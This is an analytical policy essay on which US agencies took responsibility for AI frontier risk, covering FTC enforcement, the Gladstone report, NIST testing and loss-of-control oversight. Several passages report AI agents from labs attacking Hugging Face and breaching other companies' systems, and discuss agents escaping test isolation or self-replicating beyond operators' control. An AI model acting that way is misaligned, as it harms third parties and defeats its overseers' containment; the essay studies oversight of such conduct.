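The heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on 25 April 2023. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC, DOJ, CFPB and EEOC Release Joint Statement on Enforcement* (2023), it addressed discrimination and bias in "automated systems". The term covers ordinary credit-scoring programs as well as chatbots. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023) quotes the warning that such systems could "automate unlawful discrimination" in credit, housing and employment.

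Each agency named laws that it already enforced:

| Agency | Legal basis | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Consumer finance laws, including the duty to explain a refusal of credit | A lender says its algorithm is too complex to explain |
| Civil Rights Division | The Constitution and civil rights statutes, including the Fair Housing Act | Tenant-screening software discriminates by race |
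| EEOC | Employment discrimination laws | Hiring software screens out disabled applicants |
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices | A company makes unsupported claims about AI, or deploys it without assessing the risks |

The agencies traced discrimination to unrepresentative or biased data, systems too opaque for anyone to check, and designers who misunderstand how people will use their product. In a press release from the CFPB (2023), EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows promised to stop AI from becoming a "high-tech pathway to discrimination".

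Nahra (2023), in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination*, judged that the agencies' statement broke no new ground. That is right about the law, but the statement was still a claim when it was issued. The agencies could act quickly because the laws they enforce regulate conduct, regardless of the technology involved. An employer who unlawfully rejects disabled applicants is liable whether a manager or a program makes the decision.

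The same laws offer little help with frontier risk. Most of them cover lending, employment and housing, so they usually wouldn't apply when someone asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. Only the FTC had a law broad enough to be worth trying, since Section 5 covers most businesses other than banks, airlines and genuine nonprofits. The FTC's warning about deploying AI without assessing the risks could in principle apply to a frontier model.

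The commitment to fight automated discrimination weakened after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice has unequal results without proof of intent. Software often discriminates in this way, so the order made the statement much weaker in practice, although the statutes remained.

### The FTC's cases under two chairs

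In July 2023 news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. FTC staff had sent the company a 20-page demand for records, asking about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people and a fault that had exposed some users' data. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI as a result.

In September 2024 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, announced five cases involving AI. Four were about exaggerated promises, such as a "robot lawyer" and easy income from online shops that AI would supposedly run. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. The Rytr case is the most relevant to frontier risk because the company sold a tool with many uses that other people could misuse to harm strangers, just as they could misuse an AI model to get help with a cyberattack or a nerve agent.

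Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that the ban on unfair practices requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that punishing a developer for what others might do with its tool stretched the FTC's authority. Ferguson became chair in 2025, and by the end of that year the FTC had cancelled its order against Rytr. If his view prevails, the FTC can do little about the misuse of frontier models until it has harmed someone.

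Under Ferguson, the FTC continued to scrutinize AI. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that such orders let the FTC study an industry without pursuing a particular violation. Staff asked how the companies evaluated the chatbots' safety and, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), how they made money from users' attention. Parents were already suing some of the companies over their teenagers' suicides.

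This harm was serious but narrower. The FTC chose companies by what they offered to the public, so its list included Snap and Instagram but not Anthropic, a leading frontier developer.

### Discrimination law turned around

The FTC (2026) asked in July for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The commissioners argued that such companies might be deceiving customers who expect accuracy, and that federal law could override conflicting state laws. They criticised Colorado's AI law for appearing to force companies to change what their models produce. Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025.

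The proposal reverses much of what the FTC said in 2023, when Khan used Section 5 to warn companies about biased software. Ferguson is now using it to warn them about some ways of correcting that bias. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could be deceiving consumers under the proposal even if it had steered its system to comply with anti-discrimination laws.

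The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by letting officials judge which answers were accurate enough, and that it exceeded the FTC's authority under Section 5. The objection to overriding state laws seems strong. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) had pointed out in March that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law, and that state rules on unfair practices are valid unless the two laws truly conflict.

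None of this was aimed at frontier risk, though a broad version of the proposal could affect safeguards. For example, a developer might, without telling users, train a model to give vague answers about pathogens. The FTC was concerned with ideological aims, which probably excludes this example, but the developer's lawyers might still advise it to disclose the practice.

### The investigation of rogue agents

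The FTC began to address frontier risk much more directly in autumn 2026. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls the investigation the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The FTC also planned to demand information from METR, which had investigated security incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC probably cannot sue METR, because it is a nonprofit, but can still require it to provide evidence.

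Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Ferguson already had concerns about the companies, the official said, and the attack made them more urgent. If so, the FTC acted before the most alarming evidence appeared, but the timing comes from the agency itself. Nobody has published a presidential order for the investigation, so the FTC appears to have claimed this role rather than been assigned it.

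It is harder to tell how independent the FTC was. In February 2025, Trump had ordered independent regulators to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. On 4 October he named Ferguson one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. But Ferguson also runs the FTC, which can issue subpoenas and take companies to court.

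The FTC used those powers ten days later. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

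Ferguson thinks companies should answer for what their AI agents do. At a Reuters event in September, he objected to language that treats agents as people because it could help companies escape blame. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This approach works well for liability because it puts responsibility on someone who can pay and make changes. It fits loss of control less well because in those cases the tool does something nobody told it to do. An investigator would have to ask whether the developer took enough care in building, testing and containing it.

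### How far Section 5 reaches

The FTC can bring a case under Section 5 in two ways. One is deception, for which it must show that a company misled reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. This probably explains why it asked for marketing materials as well as incident records. If a company advertised that it kept its agents isolated during tests, and they repeatedly got out, the FTC would not need to prove that the agents could cause a catastrophe. It could also enforce public promises, such as the voluntary standards that developers agreed with Trump on 29 September, though companies can avoid this by making vague promises.

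A practice can be unfair even if the company broke no promise. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC has long used its power over unfair practices against companies that protect personal data badly. A case over the Hugging Face attack could be similar, since the site's users could do little to prevent another company's agents from attacking it. The FTC would still have to show that consumers suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury.

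A rare catastrophe is harder to fit into the FTC's unfairness test. Suppose a model adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would kill a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, far more than from most defective products, but an outbreak in any given year is unlikely. The FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness counts a "significant risk of concrete harm" as substantial injury. That could cover such a case, but the courts have not settled whether it does.

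Even a successful case would not give the FTC control over model releases. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and the section does not require developers to submit models for approval. The FTC can seek an order that changes a company's practices, but in 2018 an appeals court threw out one that required the medical laboratory LabMD to have "reasonable" data security, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order on AI agents would need to specify the kind of isolation or monitoring the developer must use, which the NIST institute knows more about than the FTC does.

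The law therefore let the FTC investigate some failures of control, especially after they had harmed someone, but gave it no general power to prevent them. Officials could use the subpoenas to get some of the information that Commerce had wanted in regular reports, but only from the companies under investigation. Ferguson also opposed new laws for the time being. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported his doubts about companies that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit AI development. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, so it could obstruct such an agreement while investigating the dangers that led companies to want one.

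### The Gladstone report

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation took an interest in frontier risk before any of these regulators did. Work on its report began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. The bureau hired Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm founded the year before. Time magazine reported that the contract was worth $250,000, one-fortieth of the NIST institute's later annual budget.

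*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud companies, AI safety organisations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at frontier laboratories. It focuses on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control of AI, and compares both to weapons of mass destruction, a familiar subject for the bureau's staff.

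Their plan, published in March 2024, would begin with steps the executive branch could take within one to three years: setting up an observatory to follow advanced AI, imposing temporary safeguards on developers and controlling the supply of chips. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and issue licences, and would pass laws on civil and criminal liability. Finally, an international agency would check that countries complied. According to press reports, developers would need permission to train a model above one computing threshold, and training above a second, higher threshold would be illegal.

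Harris and colleagues explained the trade-offs using "breakout" time, which is how long someone starting from scratch would need to train a model equal to the best available. Their example rules aimed for a breakout time of 18 months to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, under worst-case assumptions. This would be a strict limit. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so a developer could average no more than about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A cluster running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach that rate with a theoretical maximum of about 10¹⁸ operations per second, a hundredth of the reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's order. If better methods halved the computing needed, regulators would have to halve the limit to keep the same delay.

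Breakout time also doesn't account for people who download a model's weights instead of training their own. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of a model comparable to GPT-4. The report acknowledged that open models spread easily and anticipated that regulators would update the thresholds, but after Meta's release no limit on training could have restored an 18-month delay for GPT-4.

### Weak evidence and a disclaimer

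The evidence was too thin to support the recommendations. Interviews are useful for learning what insiders fear, but outsiders can't check what unnamed employees said or whether the people who agreed to talk were unusually worried. The 13-page executive summary cites 14 sources: five statements or documents from AI companies, five news stories, two earlier works by Gladstone, one tweet, and only one technical paper. The full plan is much longer, but the summary relies heavily on developers' statements to establish the danger.

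Press reports also included estimates that Gladstone had collected privately from people at the laboratories, who put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent. Gladstone warned that these figures were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but this doesn't refute the estimates, since even the highest left an 80 per cent chance of no such incident. The figures were still a poor basis for criminal penalties. Harris and colleagues accepted that some of their recommendations might be flawed and asked for experts to vet them.

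The first page of the report states that the contents are the authors' responsibility and "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State". Such notices are common on commissioned work, so this one is not a sign that officials disliked the conclusions. But the notice let the bureau receive a proposal for a powerful new regulator without having to defend it to Congress, the White House or the companies.

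### What the State Department did next

There is no public sign that the bureau adopted the plan, sought money for it or asked Congress to create the regulator. The bureau could not have issued the licences itself, because the State Department conducts diplomacy and has no general authority over American software companies.

ExecutiveGov reported on another AI study for the State Department, which Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, had requested from the department's International Security Advisory Board. The study covered subjects including nuclear proliferation, biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapons and exports. These subjects were closer to the department's usual work than a licensing agency, but the board's work was also a study rather than a programme.

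In 2025 the State Department merged the bureau that hired Gladstone with its arms control bureau, as part of a wider reorganisation. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno (2026) told senators in March that the changes were meant to unite the department's security work and end "fragmented efforts".

Trump's 2025 Action Plan told the State Department to work with Commerce, Defense and Energy on a diplomatic strategy for an alliance on AI. MeriTalk reported that one aim was to stop allies from supplying adversaries with technology that the United States wanted to restrict. Gladstone's report had similarly proposed a joint system with allies to control the AI supply chain, though there is no evidence that the White House took the idea from it.

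## Which agencies reached for frontier risk and which did not

The table below compares the agencies on five questions, with separate entries for parts of Homeland Security and Energy that behaved differently. "None public" means nobody has published a separate dollar amount for the work.

| Agency | Harms named | Instrument | Money | Who moved first | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
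| NIST institute | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; autonomous models from 2024; some narrower harms | Voluntary testing, guidelines | $10 million a year | The President for the unit; the institute for its test agreements | Still testing, but no longer publishing reports on models |
| BIS | Misuse, loss of control, theft of model weights | Compulsory reports, export licences | None public | The President for reports; probably BIS for licences on weights | Both ended; controls on chips remain |
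| Homeland Security's AI board | Mainly narrower harms | Advice | None public | The President | Abolished in March 2025 |
| Homeland Security's weapons office | Chemical and biological misuse | Advice | None public | The President | Closed, with its duties divided |
| CISA | Insecure networks, cyberattacks; escaping models since October 2026 | Advice; binding directives for civilian agencies | White House proposed a $707 million cut | Mostly the President | Active and rehiring after deep cuts |
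| Energy's FASST programme | Few, since it was mainly for building AI | Spending | $2.4 billion a year proposed, none granted | The laboratories and the department | Never passed; the Genesis Mission resembles it |
| NNSA, within Energy | Nuclear misuse | Voluntary classified testing | None public | The President for testing tools; NNSA and Anthropic for the classifier | Unclear |
| Defense Department's AI office | Failures of the department's own AI | Internal policy, contracts | About $100 million over two years for one unit | The department | Active under a new name |
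| NSA | Stolen or sabotaged AI from 2023; cyberattacks from 2024 | Advice, classified testing | None public | The NSA for its centre; two presidents for testing | Active, with a larger role |
| FTC | Fraud, bias and deception; rogue agents since 2026 | Lawsuits, subpoenas | None public | The FTC | Active, with different priorities |
| CFPB, EEOC and Civil Rights Division | Discrimination | Existing laws | None needed | The agencies | Laws remain, with less enforcement |
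| State Department bureau | Misuse and loss of control | Commissioned study | $250,000 | The bureau | Merged into another bureau, with no visible follow-up |

Only the NIST institute had a published budget for judging companies' models. The NSA, the NNSA and BIS paid for their work out of larger budgets, so it's impossible to rank the agencies by what they spent on frontier risk.

### Sorting the agencies

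Agencies can easily name a danger, so what they did about developers and their models is better evidence than what they announced.

By that standard, two bodies took on several frontier risks. The NIST institute tested models' abilities in hacking and biology and was instructed to test for more. BIS asked developers about every danger listed in the 2023 executive order, though it is known to have sent only one survey and never finished its rule. Both belong to the Commerce Department, which makes neither weapons nor intelligence assessments.

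The NNSA and the NSA each took on one risk their staff already understood: nuclear weapons for the NNSA and hacking for the NSA. The NSA first worked on the narrower task of protecting AI systems from enemies, and began judging what models can do only after Biden told it to.

The Defense Department's AI office, the CFPB, the EEOC and the Civil Rights Division kept to harms narrower than frontier risk. So did the FTC until 2026, when it started investigating AI agents that had attacked other people's computers. The State Department bureau fits none of these groups, because paying for a study is not the same as publicly claiming responsibility for what the study describes.

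### Two departments that are hard to place

Homeland Security's board dealt mostly with narrower harms, while the department's weapons report dealt with a frontier risk. The report shows that the department had people who understood that risk, but it is weaker evidence that the department wanted to be in charge of it. Biden's 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, asked the department for recommendations "for regulating or overseeing" the training and release of risky models, but the department's weapons office chose not to put regulation first.

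Biden also meant to make some of the department's infrastructure advice compulsory. His order gave two senior White House officials 240 days after the department finished its guidelines to coordinate steps towards mandating them. The department published the guidelines on 29 April 2024, so the deadline fell around Christmas, less than four weeks before Trump took office. The mandate does not appear to have followed. It would have applied to businesses such as power companies and banks, not to developers of frontier models, so it would not have changed how this section classifies the department.

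On balance, Homeland Security belongs with the agencies that kept to narrower harms. Its weapons office was an exception. If counted as a separate agency, it would belong with the NNSA, because both were groups of specialists working on the danger they knew. CISA moved towards frontier risk in 2026, but largely on Trump's orders and mostly in its role of defending networks.

The Energy Department is harder to classify because its money, orders and published work suggest different answers. The $2.4 billion proposal suggests that it wanted to build AI. Its orders made it responsible for several frontier risks, including chemical, biological, nuclear and infrastructure threats. But its only known work with a frontier model was on nuclear weapons.

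An agency's published work seems the best guide to which risks it took on, since orders and bills show only what a president wanted or sponsors hoped to spend. By that measure, the Department of Energy, like the NSA, took on one risk within its expertise. This is less certain because the department could have run classified tests on chemical weapons without telling anyone outside the government.

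The Energy Department's role in testing models also became less secure in June 2026. The White House order on cyber testing does not mention the department, and the memorandum that followed ended the department's published duty to test models. NNSA staff could perhaps keep testing through joint red-team exercises, which the memorandum suggests as one way to help companies secure their AI.

### Who took responsibility for loss of control

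The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists three dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The order has a separate subsection on weapons, with tasks and deadlines for several departments. For cyberattacks, it assigned benchmarks to NIST and pilot projects to two departments. It contains almost nothing on the evasion of human control beyond the definition.

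The rules on company reports came closest to giving officials a task. Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Self-replication matters here because a model that copies itself onto other machines could escape its operators. But officials only had to collect these results, not run tests themselves.

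In a 2024 memorandum, Biden filled part of the gap by telling the NIST institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own. He still treated this risk more lightly than misuse. The institute's guidance for developers had to explain how to measure abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to cyberattacks, but it did not have to cover measuring autonomy or deception. Biden also told eight bodies, including the Defense and Energy departments, to prioritize research on AI safety, which "may include" work on interpretability. He set no deadline for this research and put nobody in charge of it.

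The institute's first two published evaluations did not directly test for deception or resistance to control, and Lutnick's 2025 list of its tasks left out autonomous models. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026. The replacement calls for research on "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that the system pursues chosen objectives. This is close to alignment, but the replacement applies it to AI that the security agencies themselves use. From that month, no published presidential order directed any agency to test companies' models for loss of control.

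The administration's voluntary cyber tests measure how well a model can break into a computer, but not whether it will break into one that its developer never told it to attack. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration finished designing the tests on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Those breaches also raised the question of whether models will attack without being told to, and two models with the same test score could behave quite differently in this respect.

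Officials began to address loss of control more directly that autumn, mostly in response to incidents. The FTC demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic, and CISA and the NSA issued advice on keeping models inside their test environments. Trump's Super Intelligence Force told AI laboratories to report incidents and rogue behaviour, Stan reported in October (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

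The force has come closer than any single agency to taking charge of frontier risk. But it has no statutory authority, and it left auditing to outsiders whom the developers would hire and pay, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The value of the audits will depend largely on who decides what the auditors examine and who sees their findings.

Some members of Congress want to make the Commerce Department responsible for loss of control. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator there with power to block dangerous models. One of them, a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the NIST institute limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, a long time at the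 present pace of AI. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal had chosen the Energy Department for a similar task, so even lawmakers who want an agency to take this responsibility disagree about which one.

Agencies have paid much steadier attention to misuse than to loss of control, though not to every form of misuse. By the end of 2026, the NIST institute, the NSA and CISA all had work connected with AI-assisted cyberattacks. For chemical and biological weapons, the shared classified programme that Biden ordered and the Homeland Security office that studied them were gone, which left the institute as the main body with a published task. Official documents had mentioned loss of control for three years, but no agency had a lasting public duty to test for it.

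### What the agencies had in common

The NNSA and the NSA had decades of technical knowledge before they looked at a frontier model. The NIST institute had less, so it hired AI specialists and borrowed experts on weapons and hacking from other agencies. But technical knowledge alone did not lead an agency to take up frontier risk. Technical staff in the Defense Department's AI office spent more than a year on language models, but they studied only the department's own use of them.

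No agency could both require a developer to hand over a model and examine it with its own experts. BIS and the FTC could compel companies to answer questions, but neither tested models. The NIST institute and the NNSA tested models without any power to demand them, and the published rules give the NSA no such power either.

The testers therefore depended on companies' goodwill. Five leading developers had signed agreements by May 2026, which made this less of an obstacle. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced an accord with the industry in September. Testers who rely on goodwill can lose their access, so they have a reason to avoid offending the companies they examine.

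It is also becoming less clear how voluntary the cooperation is. One of the three bills in Congress would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

An agency's size was a weak guide to whether it addressed frontier risks. The small NIST institute covered the widest range of risks, but the NSA, which is large, also took on a frontier risk. The Defense Department's AI office, part of the largest department in the government, covered no risks beyond those of its own systems.

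The legal form of each effort helps explain how long it lasted. BIS's reporting requirement came from an executive order and ended with it. Homeland Security's board came from the same order, and a Secretary could abolish it with a notice. Statutes gave some protection. The FTC and CISA kept their basic powers under a new President, though their leaders could still change how they used them, and Congress itself closed Homeland Security's weapons office. The NIST institute doesn't fit this pattern, because it outlasted the change of President even though no statute or executive order had expressly created it.

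### Leaving out assigned tasks

Much of this work was assigned, so the sorting looks different if it counts only what agencies did before an order or beyond one:

| Agency | All known work | Only what the agency appears to have started |
|---|---|---|
| NIST institute | Several frontier risks | Test agreements with developers |
| BIS | Several frontier risks | Probably the licences for exporting model weights |
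| NNSA | Nuclear weapons | Helping to build a safeguard for Claude |
| NSA | Cyberattacks | Protecting AI systems; later, a reported request to pause cryptography research |
| Homeland Security | Narrower harms and one weapons report | AI for its own staff, and perhaps the 2026 advice on containing models |
| Defense Department's AI office | Narrower harms | Narrower harms |
| FTC | Narrower harms, then rogue agents | The same |
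| State Department bureau | A study | The same |

Homeland Security and BIS change most without Biden's orders. Homeland Security would have no board or weapons report, and BIS would have no survey of developers or proposed rule. The Energy Department as a whole would look more like a builder of AI, since it promoted FASST before it had any orders on frontier models but ran tests of AI models for nuclear risks only after it was told to develop them.

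The NIST institute has a stronger claim to have acted on its own initiative than its dependence on orders might suggest. MeriTalk described the institute as "ahead of the curve" when Biden signed the 2024 memorandum, because it had already reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and published its first guidance on dual-use models. Only the agreements support this claim, because the 2023 order had required the guidance.

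The right-hand column leaves out assigned tasks, some of which the agencies may have asked for, so it probably understates their interest.

Before Biden's order of October 2023, agencies that acted on their own were mostly concerned with discrimination, using or building AI, or protecting it from enemies. Only the State Department bureau was looking at frontier risk, and it had hired someone else to do the work. Later claims on frontier risk usually came from agencies that a president had already given a related task. The institute was told to write guidelines before it signed its test agreements, BIS to collect reports before it tried to license exports of model weights, and the NNSA to develop tests before it helped build a safeguard. The NSA was already measuring models' hacking abilities when it reportedly asked companies to pause their work on cryptography.

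The FTC is the main exception, since no president had given it a task on frontier models before it began investigating rogue agents.

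## How well the theories explain the record

No single theory explains which agencies took on frontier risk. The theory that politicians decide explains the timing best, because most of the work started or stopped on dates that a president or his appointees chose. Halperin's idea of a core mission explains the content of the work best, since the older security agencies mostly took on dangers their staff already understood. Niskanen's theory of budget growth explains the record least well, although it fits the largest funding request.

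### Budgets

The Energy Department's $2.4 billion proposal is what Niskanen would expect from a bureau that sees public demand rising. The department's response to an earlier order strengthens the case. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing their legal authority over AI and any rules they intended to make. Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for these plans in late 2022 and reported in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) that the Energy Department had written "None" in every section. Less than a year later, its deputy secretary was promoting FASST to the Senate. The department had seen no role for itself in regulating AI, but it saw a very large one in building it, which also came with supercomputers. However, the empty plan may have been accurate, because the department has few powers over AI companies.

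The NIST institute took on the widest range of frontier risks with $10 million a year. NIST asked Congress for much more, which fits Niskanen's theory of what officials want. But in his theory, a bureau also makes something close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can't work below its minimum cost. Congress kept the institute's budget flat for three years while the institute went from a handful of evaluations to more than 40, partly by borrowing specialists whom other agencies paid. Niskanen's model does not allow for such borrowing. Miller and Moe's version, in which the legislature bargains, fits better.

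Most of the other agencies are not known to have asked for money to judge companies' models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, had made no specific request to fund it in fiscal 2027. This is weak evidence against Niskanen's theory, since agencies prepare their requests many months ahead and Trump ordered the clearinghouse only in June 2026. The Defense Department's AI office is stronger evidence against it. By Niskanen's reasoning, the office should have asked for a testing budget as soon as alarm about weapons and cyberattacks began to grow.

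### Small units and who designed them

In Dunleavy's theory, senior officials want small units that do interesting work near the centre of power, and the institute's first director described something similar. In an interview published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Elizabeth Kelly compared running the institute to creating a nimble start-up inside government. She said the institute had to be nimble because frontier models were so new and changed so fast, and she gave this as a reason why it was not a regulator.

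The institute's daily work fits Dunleavy's theory less well. Kelly wanted testing, guidance and research in one organisation so that each could inform the others, and she acknowledged that this was unusual for a government body. Officials who thought as Dunleavy describes would have kept the guidance work and sent most of the testing to a laboratory or contractor. The institute later used a contractor for its chemistry benchmark, but its own staff continued to evaluate models.

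NIST's officials also probably did not choose the institute's form. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), credits the President in its title. Kelly was still working at the White House when Biden signed the 2023 executive order, and the department later called her a driving force behind the order's domestic provisions. If she also helped design the institute she went on to lead, that would resemble bureau-shaping by a White House aide rather than by anyone at NIST. There is no evidence that she planned it.

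Britain and Japan set up safety institutes at about the same time as the United States. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) compares the three and notes that each government kept its institute inside the state: Britain in its science ministry, the United States at NIST, and Japan in its economy ministry's agency for promoting information technology. The private interests of NIST's managers can't explain why three governments made such similar choices. The governments were probably responding to the same technology and copying each other.

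Two smaller efforts fit Dunleavy better. Under Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register, Homeland Security had to put "AI experts from the private sector, academia, and government" on its advisory board. Mayorkas gave most of the seats to the heads of large companies and chaired the board himself, so he gained a prominent policy role with very little routine work. The State Department bureau had a small firm do the interviews and drafting for its study. Both choices also have innocent explanations. Chief executives can commit their companies to a recommendation, and the bureau may have had nobody qualified to do the study.

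### Autonomy at the Pentagon and at NIST

The Defense Department's AI office offers only weak support for Wilson's theory. As he would predict, it stayed away from testing companies' models for dangers to the public, which could have brought quarrels with suppliers and supervision by civilian agencies. But Wilson's best examples are of leaders who resisted taking on work, such as Hoover with drug cases, and nobody is known to have offered this work to the Pentagon's AI office.

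The department's idea of testing is also consistent with both theories. Klare quotes the June 2026 memorandum as requiring rigorous testing of AI "to protect American warfighters", so that systems are secure, reliable and able to work together. An office that cared only about its core mission would test for these qualities, and so would one that was avoiding controversy.

The dispute with Anthropic is hard to explain with Wilson's theory. Executives who want to avoid conflict do not usually declare an American supplier a security risk and then defend the decision in two courts. But Hegseth was also resisting an outsider's control, as Wilson says executives do. If the theory can explain both avoiding a fight and starting one, the Pentagon's conduct is a weak test of it.

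NIST is a better test because people could see the threat to its independence in advance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* (McBride, 2024) argued that the agency had succeeded by keeping politics out of science and concentrating on measurement. It warned that proposals for NIST to evaluate AI systems itself, together with an increasingly politicised institute, could draw the agency into a political fight. Wilson would expect NIST's leaders to resist such a task, but its director welcomed it, at least in public.

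Much of what McBride feared then happened. Lutnick associated the institute's earlier work with censorship, and the White House later stopped it from publishing its reviews. Kelly had presented the institute's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. This lack of power gave companies little reason to sue, but it did not protect the institute from the President's staff. Wilson's theory was therefore wrong that NIST would refuse the task, or at least that it could, but right about the harm the task would bring.

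### Separating core mission from reputation

Halperin's and Carpenter's theories both predict that nuclear weapons scientists will test models for nuclear knowledge and that the NSA will test them for hacking. These tasks are closest to each agency's core mission and also draw on skills found nowhere else. The theories are easier to tell apart when an agency had a risk at the center of its mission but had lost its special standing, or when it had built a reputation on work outside its parent's core mission.

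CISA is an example of the first. It exists mainly to protect networks and infrastructure from hackers, so Halperin would expect its staff to want a large part in judging which models are dangerously good at hacking. Trump's 2026 executive order gave CISA a part in the process but left the decision to the NSA's director. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had by then forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, while the NSA had largely escaped deep cuts. Carpenter's theory explains this outcome better, because politicians have little reason to defer to an agency whose experts have left. The two theories are compatible here, since Halperin's is mainly about what officials want and Carpenter's about what politicians let them have.

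The NIST institute is an example of the second. Judging whether a model could help a terrorist was new to NIST, and some of its scientists reportedly resented how the institute was staffed for this work. Yet the institute kept testing after the change of president. Carpenter would attribute this to its rare skills and its supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. In 2026 a CNN story carried by KQ2 found that much of the industry still considered it the natural point of contact for testing and standards.

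Its status as a government body made it harder to replace. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* argues that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, because companies that refused could face stronger measures later. A private evaluator with equally good tests would not have that advantage.

Support kept the institute open but didn't win it autonomy in Carpenter's sense, which requires politicians to let officials act as they wish. After the June 2026 order to stop publishing, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) called the institute's experts a trusted resource for American developers and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. Budd is a Republican, like the President. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The institute's coalition was also narrower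 than the one Pinchot built for the Forest Service, because many of its most active supporters were companies whose products it tested.

In his version of the reputation theory, Maor expects a regulator to announce its authority when a rival acts or when alarming news arrives. Axios noted that the institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of AI models. NIST is not a regulator, but the sequence fits Maor's prediction. Staff must have negotiated the agreements earlier, though, so the news could at most have influenced when they announced them.

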